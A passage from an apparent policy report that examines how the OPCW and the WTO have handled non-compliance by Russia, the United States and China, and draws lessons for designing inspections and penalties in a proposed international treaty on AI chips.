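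The other obstacle is getting enough votes, especially in the Executive Council. The Conference can suspend a state in this way only if the Council recommends it, which takes 28 votes. In April 2018, when anger over Salisbury was at its height, only 15 Council members voted against Russia's proposal for a joint inquiry. The 17 abstentions did not hurt Britain, because the proposal could fail without a majority against it. But a motion against Russia would fail if the same 17 members abstained.

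FDD reports that Western governments have repeatedly assembled two-thirds majorities at the OPCW but seem to fear defections if they propose measures aimed directly at Moscow. The figures in its memo make that fear look reasonable. In late 2023 the Conference voted 69 to 10 to recommend limits on exports that could help Syria's weapons programme, but a record 45 members abstained and another 69 were absent or did not vote. Syria was by then an isolated state with a long record of proven attacks. Russia sells far more grain, arms and fuel than Syria does, and if a motion against it failed, it would look as though the OPCW had cleared it.

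Some governments may also worry that Russia would leave the Convention. Any member can do so with 90 days' notice, and Russia quit the UN Human Rights Council on the day the General Assembly suspended it. Russia's ambassador says the country has almost 37 per cent of the declared sites in Eastern Europe that are subject to OPCW inspection (TASS, *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*). If Russia left, inspectors would lose access to its sites. The threat of withdrawal would be far more serious in a chip treaty, because an American or Chinese exit would remove a large share of the world's advanced chips from inspection.

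FDD thinks members should take the risk. In February 2024 it proposed that the Council give Russia 90 days to comply and then move to suspend it, as with Syria. It notes that Russia became less obstructive after Syria's suspension, but that is weak evidence of how Russia would react to its own. FDD also suggests that Moscow may have behaved better because it hoped to keep its Council seat. A stronger reason to doubt a walkout is that Russia still finds the OPCW useful. It brings accusations against Ukraine there, wants the inspectors to visit and stands for the Council every year.

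Members did not adopt the plan, and Syria's example gives limited reason to think it would have worked. Assad's government never complied after its suspension, and Syria began to cooperate seriously only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

### Four lost elections

Russia had sat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons since the organisation began. In November 2023, four countries competed for three Eastern European seats. Russia came last, and it has lost every Council election since.

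| Election | Winners | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | 65 |
| November 2024 | Czechia (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland (117), Estonia (111) | 46 |

TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat* gives Russia's totals for the first three years and reports that Russia fell one vote short of the required minimum in 2023. *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Krychkovska, 2025) gives Ukraine's 2025 total of 99 votes. Ukraine's foreign minister announced the latest result, according to Укрінформ's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не пройшла до Виконавчої ради Організації із заборони хімзброї* (2026).

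The number of seats and the rival candidates changed from year to year, so the vote totals are not perfectly comparable. The best comparison is between 2024 and 2026, because Russia faced two opponents for two seats in both years. Its support fell from 56 votes to 46.

Russia calls this bloc politics. After the 2026 vote, its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with shared military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council (Теляшев, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). He also called the voting formula unfair because it forced Russia and its supporters to give votes to their opponents.

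The first complaint has some substance. Four of the five countries that won seats in 2025 and 2026 belong to NATO, and the fifth is at war with Russia. A third of the Council is also enough to block its decisions. But NATO's 32 members can't account for the result on their own. If each country had to vote for two candidates in 2026, as Tarabrin's second complaint implies, the 274 votes came from 137 countries, and 91 of them did not vote for Russia. Most of those 91 were outside NATO, and the ballot was secret, so they could have supported Russia without annoying the United States.

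Tarabrin's better argument rests on Article VIII of the treaty, under which one of Eastern Europe's five seats should go "as a rule" to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. Russia told the Conference in 2024 that its many declared sites, and its experience of destroying the world's largest chemical arsenal, entitled it to a place. The other members read "as a rule" as allowing an exception. The drafters of a chip treaty would have to choose between similarly loose wording and guaranteed seats for the largest chip powers, which would keep them even after a proven violation.

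### What the seat was worth

Russia cared enough about its seat to bargain for it. In March 2023 the Council was choosing a new chair, and Romania was the only candidate. An official close to the OPCW told FDD that Russia offered its support in exchange for a promise that it could stay on the Council. The others refused, and Romania became chair anyway.

Without its Council seat, Russia cannot cast one of the 41 votes, chair the Council, or bargain as a member over decisions that the Council prefers to take by consensus. It can still attend as an observer, and the OPCW (2025) lists it as one at a Council session, along with Sweden, Türkiye and more than a dozen others. It can also still vote in the annual Conference. At the May 2023 review conference, which is held every five years and works by consensus, Russia and a handful of partners prevented members from adopting any final document.

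The chemical attacks may not be why Russia lost its seat on the OPCW council. Council terms last two years, so Russia must have won its last one in 2021, after both the Salisbury and Navalny poisonings. The new factor in 2023 was the invasion of Ukraine. Russia also lost elections at the UN's civil aviation agency in 2022 and its shipping agency in December 2023, neither of which deals with chemical weapons. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the OPCW vote a "logical result" of Russian aggression, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*.

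The chemical evidence may have mattered more in later votes. The OPCW released its first findings from Illinka eight days before the 2024 election, and Ukraine's government considered them crucial to the outcome, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia excluded from key Chemical Weapons Council for second year in row* (2024). Russia received nine fewer votes than the year before. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, and the secret ballot leaves no record of states' reasons, but the timing is at least consistent with it.

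There is little sign that any of this changed what Russian troops do. Ukraine says it recorded 4,950 uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals between February 2023 and late November 2024, with three deaths, according to 112.ua's *Russia has once again failed to secure a seat*. Ukrinform's *Ukraine presents to OPCW evidence of Russia's gross violations* puts the total above 6,900 by February 2025, and УНН's *Україна передала країнам-учасницям Конвенції результати розслідування застосування рф хімічних боєприпасів* (2026) puts it above 14,000 by November 2026. If the counts are comparable, the pace was about 230 a month until November 2024, then about 650 over the winter, and has averaged roughly 340 since. The figures all come from Ukraine, a party to the war, and the OPCW has tested only a tiny fraction of the cases. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, but the figures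 give no support to the idea that losing elections in The Hague restrained Russian troops.

FDD concluded in 2024 that Russia had suffered setbacks without consequences. That still holds as a judgement on deterrence, since Russia has kept its membership and its vote in the Conference and, by Ukraine's account, the gas attacks continue. *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*, published by Lithuania's Foreign Ministry after Lithuania won a seat in 2023, gives a different view. It presents the vote as a shift in how most members see Russia's aggression and treaty violations. The three elections since then make that reading more persuasive than it was in 2023, when Russia fell one vote short of the minimum.

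Russia has therefore lost standing, and the loss has grown, though much of it is probably punishment for the invasion of Ukraine. The punishment was also slow, with five and a half years passing between the Salisbury poisoning and Russia's first lost election. A government that wanted a quick military advantage, whether from gas or from a hidden cluster of AI chips, could have gained it long before then.

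## The United States and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States has never faced accusations as grave as those against Russia, but it has weakened the same treaty in less conspicuous ways. It finished destroying its chemical weapons eleven years after the last date the Convention allows. It passed a law that lets the President refuse inspections, and in 2002 it led a campaign to remove the head of the OPCW. It stayed in the treaty and kept its seat on the Executive Council throughout, and the other members never penalised it.

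### Eleven years late

The Convention gave states ten years to destroy their chemical weapons, until 29 April 2007. Members could extend the deadline, but not past 29 April 2012. In December 2006 they granted extensions to five of the six states with declared stockpiles, according to the OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006). The United States and Russia each got the full five years, although the American ambassador had told the Executive Council that spring that the United States did not expect to finish by 2012.

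Destroying nerve agent safely is slow and expensive, and Russia had the most to destroy, about 40,000 tons compared with 28,000 for the United States. Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* put the cost of the Russian programme at roughly $6 billion in 2001, which Russia could not afford. The US Congress worsened the shortfall by cutting off American aid for one of the Russian destruction plants.

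The American delay had more to do with local politics. The Army planned to burn its weapons, but people living near the stockpiles in Colorado and Kentucky feared the smoke, so Congress ordered a search for other methods. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the treaty, it foresaw that a safer method might make the country miss the deadline, and told the President to consult Congress about an extension if that happened. The Colorado plant did not start work until 2015, and the Kentucky plant did not start until 2019.

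By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its most dangerous chemical weapons and Russia 60 per cent, according to the OPCW's annual report. The other members could not easily move the deadline, because a single opposing vote would have defeated an amendment. They did not use the treaty's penalties either. Asada (2014), in *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the Council did not consider penalties a viable option and never made the formal request required before a suspension.

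On 1 December 2011 the Conference found another way. Its decision, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), set conditions for the United States, Russia and Libya if they missed the date:

- They had to finish "in the shortest time possible" and name their own completion date.
- They had to report to every regular session of the Council, while the director-general reported separately on what inspectors had seen.
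- The full membership would review their progress every year.
- They had to invite the director-general and a Council delegation to tour the destruction plants and meet government officials.

The decision recorded the three governments' "unequivocal commitment" to the treaty, noted that the delay had other causes, and did not call anyone a violator. The US Senate had set a stricter standard for everyone in 1997, declaring that compliance should be "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments".

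The vote was 101 to 1. Iran, the only opponent, called the American delay a "clear-cut case of non-compliance" and did not mention Russia's, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline*. Asada writes that Iran thought the decision lacked, among other things, a formal recognition of non-compliance, a report of it to the United Nations and a short, fixed time limit. Iran had also alleged that Washington planned to keep some of its weapons. The American ambassador dismissed this as "patently false" in the U.S. government's *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*.

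Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator of the treaty, thought Iran was really objecting to how it had been treated over its nuclear programme. He may well be right, but Iran was correct about the law, because nobody had the power to extend the 2012 deadline.

Batsanov also called the decision a good solution "under the circumstances". He was hardly neutral, but the outcome supports his view. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, ahead of the September 2023 date it had set in 2012. Inspectors monitored the work in both countries. Suspending the American vote in The Hague would not have sped up construction of the Kentucky plant, and it might have made Congress less willing to pay for it.

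Small states got the same leniency. Asada notes that Albania missed the 2007 deadline by more than two months without asking for an extension, and it lost no rights. The Council was much stricter with Syria, which had hidden its weapons and used them.

Koplow (2012) argues in *Train Wreck* that by escaping censure, the United States harmed its own long-run interest in holding other countries to strict compliance. The following year, while the Obama administration was arguing for military strikes to enforce the ban on chemical weapons in Syria, the law professor Scoville pointed out that the United States was itself in material breach of the Convention. The embarrassment seems to have done it little harm. In September 2013 the United States and Russia, both past the deadline for destroying their own chemical weapons, negotiated the plan for Syria to give up its weapons.

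The 2011 decision would be a reasonable model for a chip treaty if, for example, a government missed the deadline for fitting flexHEGs to its existing chips. But the old shells gave the United States almost no military advantage before they were destroyed, while unmodified AI chips would keep training models. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the chips or keep them switched off until the flexHEGs were fitted. The same patience would not be justified for tampering, because a government would be hiding it.

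Another American delay did more harm because it kept inspectors out. The treaty requires each member to declare its relevant chemical plants, and the United States submitted its list in May 2000, three years late. Until then, inspectors could not make routine visits to American companies, and European companies bore most of the burden of inspections. Tucker reports that in 1999 the European states refused further industry inspections until the United States complied. Here a great power's own allies responded in kind, and it complied the next year. Their refusal may not be the only reason, since Congress had already passed the necessary law in October 1998.

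### A law for refusing inspectors

That law itself did some damage. Section 307 allows the President to deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security. But under Article IX of the Convention, as printed on the U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. The treaty also forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not have joined on condition that it might refuse, but Congress achieved much the same result through domestic law.

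The Convention already protects secrets through a procedure called managed access. The host can cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and limit which inspectors enter a particular room, but it must still make every reasonable effort to show it is complying. Amy Smithson's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay written while Congress was still debating the law, points out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted these safeguards.

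Some conservatives wanted far more than a right of refusal. In a Heritage Foundation report, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Rebarber (1994) called for a new treaty that would let the United States keep chemical weapons and spare it intrusive inspections. He suggested giving all five permanent members of the Security Council the same status, since any of them could veto enforcement anyway. According to Tucker, the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions as part of a deal with Senate leaders to get the treaty ratified. Without them, the United States might not have joined.

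The law also bars sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The Convention lets inspectors send samples off-site when necessary, provided they go to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories. Some of these laboratories are American, so inspectors might technically be able to comply with both rules. But the American government runs or funds those laboratories, so if the United States were accused, other countries would have to trust it to test its own samples. In the Salisbury case, by contrast, the OPCW could cite results from laboratories outside Britain.

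No president appears to have used section 307, and there has been little occasion to, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The sample ban has mattered little because inspectors carry their own equipment and can do most of their analysis on site. But Congress has not repealed the power to refuse inspections, which was still in the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998) in January 2026.

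A Congressional Research Service (2002) briefing records that the treaty's supporters in the United States had worried that other countries would copy the American provisions and weaken the treaty. By then India had copied both. Section 4 of the Parliament of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) allows the government to refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or of India's "economic interests". It covers fewer sites than the American law but gives the government more grounds for refusal. Another clause, in the text published by the Government of India, bars all samples from leaving the country. Tucker reported in 2001 that Russia had taken steps in the same direction.

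The exemption also made it harder for the United States to use the treaty against others. American officials accused Iran of making chemical weapons but never requested a challenge inspection there. Tucker suggests they may have wanted to protect their intelligence sources, or feared Iran would demand an inspection in return. He urged President George W. Bush to promise not to use section 307, so that Iran could not cite it as a precedent for keeping inspectors out. The exemption can't be the whole explanation, because countries without one have not requested a challenge inspection either.

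### The same exception at a data centre

A provision like section 307 would do far more damage in a chip treaty than in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most secret sites have nothing to do with making nerve agent, so a government could close many of them to inspectors without hiding a chemical weapon. With AI, inspectors would want to see the computers that a government most wants to protect. A large data centre may hold military work, intelligence files and the weights of a leading AI model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves and what a rival would most like to steal. A president could sincerely say that almost any inspection of such a building *may* threaten national security.

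A government that meant to cheat could also move its altered chips to a building with a defence contract and then refuse inspectors entry. The refusal would be legal under domestic law, and inspectors could not tell from it whether the building held altered chips or ordinary military secrets. If the United States kept this right of refusal, China would be very unlikely to agree to do without one.

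A ban on sending samples abroad would be nearly as harmful. Checking whether a factory has built a flaw into a chip may require taking the chip apart under a microscope and comparing its circuits with the design. If American and Chinese chips could be examined only in laboratories in their home countries, each government would be certifying its own hardware.

Governments keep secrets in data centres and will not sign a treaty that exposes them. Managed access is a better compromise than a right to refuse inspections. Operators could blank the screens and wipe the memory of chips chosen at random, and inspectors could then check the seals and send a few chips to laboratories in several countries. If a treaty had to exempt some military sites, it could cap the number of chips they hold and require a count of every chip that enters or leaves. The nuclear weapon states have negotiated national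 security exclusions with the IAEA, so governments will almost certainly ask for some exemption.

Negotiators of a treaty on AI chips should ask to see each country's implementing law before the treaty takes effect there. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, days before it came into force. Eighteen months later, when the other members had little leverage left, Congress passed a law giving the president the right to refuse inspections.

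### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. Members reappointed him in 2000, a year before his first term ended, but by early 2002 the United States wanted him removed. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organisation. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors might have gone there while the Bush administration was building its case for war.

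In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to declare that it had no confidence in Bustani. The motion needed 28 votes and got 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called for a special session of the full Conference, where abstentions don't count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

Money probably influenced some of those votes. The United States was the OPCW's largest contributor, and the organisation was already short of funds. According to Tucker, Bustani had warned in February 2001 that the shortage could cut industry inspections from 140 a year to 25. At the time, the United States owed almost $1.7 million for inspections on its territory. A member that falls far enough behind on its dues can lose its vote, but the Senate had declared in 1997 that the United States should keep its vote even if Congress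 failed to pay in full.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. According to the Brazilian legal news site Migalhas, he argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason for dismissal and that the Conference had given in to political pressure. In July 2003, the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set the dismissal aside and awarded him damages. Asada explains that the judges accepted the Conference's broad powers, and even that it could dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct. But they objected that Bustani had not been able to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. The ruling therefore does not settle whether Iraq was the reason for his dismissal.

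The OPCW had to pay the damages, and the United States, which was not a party to the case, faced no penalty for its part in the affair. Bustani did not return to office, and Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, had replaced him a year earlier.

Protecting a chip inspectorate from vetoes would not stop a majority from removing its head, as happened to Bustani. The head could be even more exposed than he was, since the United States and China would probably provide much of the inspectorate's money and many of its engineers. Its founding treaty could allow dismissal only for misconduct, and only after an independent panel had heard the case, since the ruling in Bustani's favour came fifteen months after he had lost his job.

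## The United States and China when the World Trade Organization rules against them

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members penalise a great power only if enough of them vote to do so. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members and oversees the main treaties on international trade, doesn't require a majority vote for penalties. If a government breaks the rules and won't stop, the country it harmed can respond with tariffs, up to a fixed amount each year, and neither the United States nor China can veto them.

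Both countries have lost many cases, so the WTO is the strongest test of formal penalties on great powers. The United States dropped its steel tariffs under threat of retaliation. But it kept subsidising cotton for years by paying Brazil, and it ignored a ruling won by Antigua. Since December 2019 it has kept the WTO's appeals court from working, so the loser of a case can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

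### From a complaint to a penalty

A dispute begins with talks. If the talks don't settle it within 60 days, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists, to hear the case. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits. The accused government can block the first request but not the second.

The panel's report becomes binding once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, and members must adopt it unless they all agree not to. That practically never happens, because the winner would have to agree too. Under the previous trade agreement, the loser could block a report against it. The WTO's rule uses the same idea as snapback in the Iran deal, which came two decades later.

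Before members adopt a report, either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. A government that loses gets a "reasonable period" to change its laws, normally up to 15 months. If it then says it has complied and the winner disagrees, another panel decides whether it has.

A country that wins its case but is still unsatisfied may retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The amount must match the harm, and an arbitrator sets it if the two sides disagree. The WTO collects no fines. The winner imposes the penalty itself, and its tariffs also raise prices for its own importers.

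The World Trade Organization allows retaliation only for harm that continues after the deadline for complying. A government can break a rule for three years while the case runs, comply on the last day and face no retaliation. A chip treaty that worked the same way would give a government time to train a model on altered chips and restore the chips before any penalty began.

### Steel and meat

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel for three years. The EU, Japan, China and five other members complained, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The rules on emergency tariffs allow faster retaliation than usual, and the EU had already published a list of about $2.2 billion of American exports it would tax. It had chosen goods from states that mattered to Bush's re-election, such as citrus fruit from Florida.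 Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, before the EU's tariffs took effect.

Bush said the tariffs had served their purpose. American manufacturers that bought steel had also lobbied against them. Even so, the timing is hard to explain without the EU's threat.

The meat case took much longer. In December 2008 Canada challenged American rules on labelling meat by country of origin. The WTO explains that under these rules, only meat from an animal born, raised and slaughtered in the United States could be labelled as exclusively American. American meatpackers found it cheaper to avoid Canadian and Mexican animals than to keep them separate. The United States lost, rewrote the rules and lost again. On 7 December 2015 an arbitrator set retaliation at about $781 million a year for Canada and $228 million for Mexico. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork eleven days later.

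### Cotton, casinos and rum

Brazil won its case against American cotton subsidies in 2005. In 2009, arbitrators approved a formula that allowed Brazil to impose about $829 million in retaliation in 2010, partly by suspending American patents and copyrights. Just before the retaliation was due to start, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It stopped paying in 2013 and settled the case in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million, after Congress changed some of the subsidies.

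American taxpayers were supporting Brazilian farmers so that the United States could keep subsidizing its own. Brazil received some compensation, but a rich country could decide that continuing to break the rules was worth paying the penalty. A chip treaty that matched penalties to harm would invite the same calculation. It would also require putting a figure on the harm, which is far harder for a secretly trained AI model than for lost cotton sales.

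Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of roughly 90,000 people, complained to the WTO in 2003 that American law shut out its internet casinos. It won in 2005, but the United States kept its restrictions. In 2007 the United States began withdrawing gambling from the services it had promised to open to foreigners, and it agreed on compensation with the EU, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua.

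Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.44 billion a year. The United States suggested $500,000, and in December 2007 the arbitrators settled on $21 million. That was about 0.002 per cent of the more than $1 trillion of goods that American companies exported that year. Tariffs that did even that much damage would have made imported food and other basics more expensive for Antigua's own people.

The arbitrators therefore let Antigua stop protecting American intellectual property instead. Antigua received formal authorisation in January 2013, and its government considered a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners. The US government called this "government-authorized piracy" and warned that it would discourage foreign investors. Antigua, which depends largely on tourism, never went ahead.

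In 2002, Mexico proposed letting a country that could not use its right to retaliate transfer that right to another WTO member. Members never adopted the idea, but it would suit a chip treaty. If every member could withhold benefits from a state caught tampering, the penalty would not depend on the size of the country that complained.

The United States has also failed to comply with a ruling won by a trading partner large enough to hurt it by retaliating. Section 211 of a 1998 spending law stopped American courts from protecting trademarks of businesses that Cuba had confiscated, including the rum brand Havana Club. The EU won its case against the law in 2002 but agreed in 2005 not to seek retaliation for the time being. By 2014 the United States had reached the 142nd addendum to its status report, in which it told members that bills to repeal or modify the section were before Congress (United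 States, 2014). Cuba's ambassador complained that the United States had done "nothing during more than 11 years", according to IP-Watch's *United States chided as TRIPS scofflaw at WTO* (2013).

Cuba blamed the lack of rules to ensure compliance, according to IP-Watch's *At WTO, nations blast US for continued failure to fix Havana Club* (2014), but that is only partly right, because the EU could have asked to retaliate and chose not to. Congress passed a new trademark law in December 2024, which Cuba said expanded Section 211, according to Prensa Latina's *Cuba*. The Appellate Body had objected that Section 211 treated different owners unequally, and Congress could fix this by applying the ban to everyone. That may be why the case was missing from the American status reports in April 2026.

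In July 2000 WTO members adopted a ruling against an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. The United States paid the EU $3.3 million to cover three years and left the law in place. In February 2015 the EU said that it "would like to resolve this case as soon as possible", according to IP-Watch's *US again target of complaints of persistent non-compliance at WTO DSB* (2015). The case was still unresolved in July 2026, when the EU used the same words (EU, 2026).

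| Case | Winner | Retaliation per year | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs | EU, with seven others | Tariffs on $2.2 billion of exports, on the EU's own list | Lifted the tariffs in 2003 |
| Meat labelling | Canada and Mexico | $1.01 billion | Repealed the rules in 2015 |
| Cotton subsidies | Brazil | $829 million for 2010 | Paid Brazil and later changed some subsidies |
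| Gambling | Antigua and Barbuda | $21 million | Kept its restrictions |
| Anti-dumping methods | China | $3.58 billion | Was still considering its options in April 2026 |
| Duties on Spanish olives | EU | $13.64 million | Failed to comply before the 2025 award |

China's award is the largest on the list, but it has had little visible effect. It concerns how American officials calculate duties on goods they believe China sells too cheaply. An arbitrator set the amount in November 2019, during the trade war, when China was already imposing tariffs on American goods without the WTO's permission. China does not appear to have used the award. In April 2026 the United States promised only to "consult with interested parties on options", according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

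The olives award, by contrast, is only $13.64 million a year. The arbitrator set it in October 2025 (Kanth, 2025, *EU gains right to retaliate to tune of $13.64 million annually*), and WTO members later authorised the EU to retaliate (*WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*).

### An appeals court with no judges

Members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The Obama administration blocked a judge's reappointment in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a new case. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

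In September 2026 the United States refused for the hundredth time to start selecting members of the WTO's Appellate Body, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. By late November it had refused 102 times, and 132 WTO members were sponsoring the proposal to begin the selection, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

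The United States says the judges invented obligations that members had never accepted, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It argues that this subjects it to rules Congress has not approved. Other governments shared some of these complaints, and the judges often missed their 90-day deadline. But in 2019 the United States rejected reforms, drafted by New Zealand's ambassador, that would have told the judges to respect the deadline and the limits on their powers. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative said in April 2026 that members should first consider whether a reformed system is possible.

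The block matters because members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. With no judges, the appeal never ends, so the loser can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing, a tactic diplomats call "appealing into the void".

The United States did it in February 2026. Two years earlier, China had challenged the Inflation Reduction Act, President Joe Biden's climate law, which gave clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit for using American steel and components. WTO rules forbid subsidies that depend on buying domestic goods. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) points out that the United States did not deny breaking these rules. Its only defense was an exception for measures that protect public morals, which it invoked against what it called China's unfair trade practices.

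The panel found no moral purpose in the law's design. American officials had promoted the credits as economic policy, and a project that used foreign steel lost the bonus but still got the basic credit. The steel rule also excluded allies such as Japan and Canada. The panel gave the United States until 1 October 2026 to withdraw the bonuses, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*.

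Instead the United States appealed. At a meeting on 24 February, it also blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports that the chair took adoption of the panel's report off the agenda because of the appeal.

Naidu concludes that the ban on such subsidies binds only countries too weak to defy it. The United States can afford huge subsidies because foreigners readily lend to it, and few developing countries could do the same. But Naidu cites estimates of hundreds of billions of dollars that cover all the law's energy credits, while the panel ruled only on the bonuses. Any government that loses a case can also use the loophole the United States created, and weaker countries have done so. Indonesia appealed a ruling against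 its nickel export ban into the void in 2022, and India has appealed several rulings the same way.

Appeals into the void also protect much larger measures. In September 2020 a panel upheld China's complaint about American duties on some $250 billion of its goods, according to AFP's *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs* (2020). The United States had pleaded public morals there too, and it appealed the following month. It has blocked rulings on its national security tariffs the same way. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025), filed in the clean-energy case, claims that the United States may take any action it considers necessary for its essential security. Panels have not accepted that a government alone can decide this. A chip treaty would raise the issue constantly, since both countries regard advanced AI as a security matter.

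Brazil will probably face the same problem. In November 2026 it asked for a panel on two additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods, and the United States blocked the request, according to the WTO. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can appeal.

In February 2026 the United States also imposed a 10 per cent surcharge on nearly all imports, saying it had a balance-of-payments problem. American law allows such a surcharge for only 150 days without a vote in Congress, and this one ended on 24 July. The WTO (2026) reports that members concluded their consultations on the surcharge in October.

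Some members have found a way around the WTO's lack of a working appeals body. The EU, China, Japan, Brazil and others have joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) and promised each other to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. The arrangement works between members that want binding rulings, and the United States has not joined. A group of states could set up a similar court for chips without waiting for the United States or China, but it could not bind either country against its will.

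The EU has gone further and passed a law that lets it retaliate even if the other side appeals to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Prensa Latina noted that this would allow the EU to act in the olives case whatever the United States did. The United States did not block that case, perhaps because of the EU law, or perhaps because $13.64 million was too little to matter.

A simpler protection would be a treaty that keeps judges in office until members elect their successors by majority. The treaty could also let a panel's ruling take effect while an appeal is under way. The WTO's founders removed the veto over rulings but left one over the appointment of judges, which did little harm for more than twenty years.

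### How China responds when it loses

China joined the WTO in 2001. By October 2021, other members had brought 47 complaints against it, covering 34 separate matters. China had settled 15 of these matters and carried out rulings in 12. Six were still in litigation, and one had lapsed.

Some of these rulings required real changes. China ended its disputed export duties and quotas on rare earths and other raw materials, although it considered these measures important for conserving its resources. It also gave up the state monopoly on importing books and recordings. The main exception was film, where it kept its import restrictions and compensated the United States by admitting more American films.

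China's record is better than the American one, but the rulings against China may have been easier to comply with. Many of the changes suited officials who already wanted to reform the economy. For example, ending discriminatory charges on foreign car parts fitted the government's industrial plans and did little damage to Chinese car makers.

Trade lawyers have three reservations about the record. The first is that China can profit from a temporary breach. The car-parts case took about three and a half years, and by the time China dropped the charges, its car industry had become the second largest in the world. Cases about anti-dumping duties can last even longer, because China usually keeps the duties in place while it reinvestigates. It put duties on American chicken in 2010 and did not remove the last of them until 2018.

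A WTO ruling covers only the measures and goods in the case, so a country can comply and still breach the rules again. After China removed its duties on rare earths, the United States and the EU had to challenge similar restrictions on other raw materials in 2016. China quickly lifted those too, but in 2025 it introduced new export controls on rare earths. China can also comply with a ruling and then pursue the same goal by other means, as it did when it went from protecting car-parts makers to subsidising electric vehicles.

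The United States has behaved similarly. It kept using "zeroing", a method of calculating anti-dumping duties, through a long series of rulings against it. Such behavior would do more damage under a chip treaty. If inspectors could object only to one kind of alteration in one model of chip, a manufacturer could move the flaw to the next model.

The tally of 12 rulings that China carried out includes one on bank cards, where compliance on paper was far from compliance in practice. In 2012 a WTO panel found that China had discriminated against foreign payment companies in favour of its own network, UnionPay. China said the following year that it had complied, but the United States disagreed. China did not issue detailed rules for foreign applicants until 2016. It licensed American Express's joint venture in 2020 and Mastercard's in 2023, by which time most Chinese shoppers were paying with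 their phones.

A more recent dispute concerns patents on the technology in mobile phones. In 2020 Chinese courts began ordering foreign patent owners not to sue phone makers in other countries, with fines of up to a million yuan a day. The EU complained in 2022. A panel mostly sided with China, but the EU could appeal to arbitrators because both parties belong to the MPIA. In July 2025 the arbitrators ruled that the Chinese policy interfered with patent rights in other countries, and gave China 90 days to comply.

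China, unlike the United States, had agreed in advance to accept such awards. But the courts appear to have mostly stopped issuing these orders before the EU complained, so their absence now is weak evidence that the award had any effect.

China made no concessions on a closely related practice, in which its courts set worldwide licence terms for patents, including foreign ones, without both parties' consent. When the EU asked for a panel on this in February 2026, China blocked the first request, saying that the issue was highly complex and that no international solution existed, according to Kanth. The Council for Innovation Promotion, an American group that lobbies for strong patents, was still complaining about this in September. Its *2026 China WTO Compliance Report* cites a Chongqing court that set global rates over Nokia's objection in 2023, and asks Washington to demand "verifiable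 changes" in how Chinese courts and agencies treat American companies.

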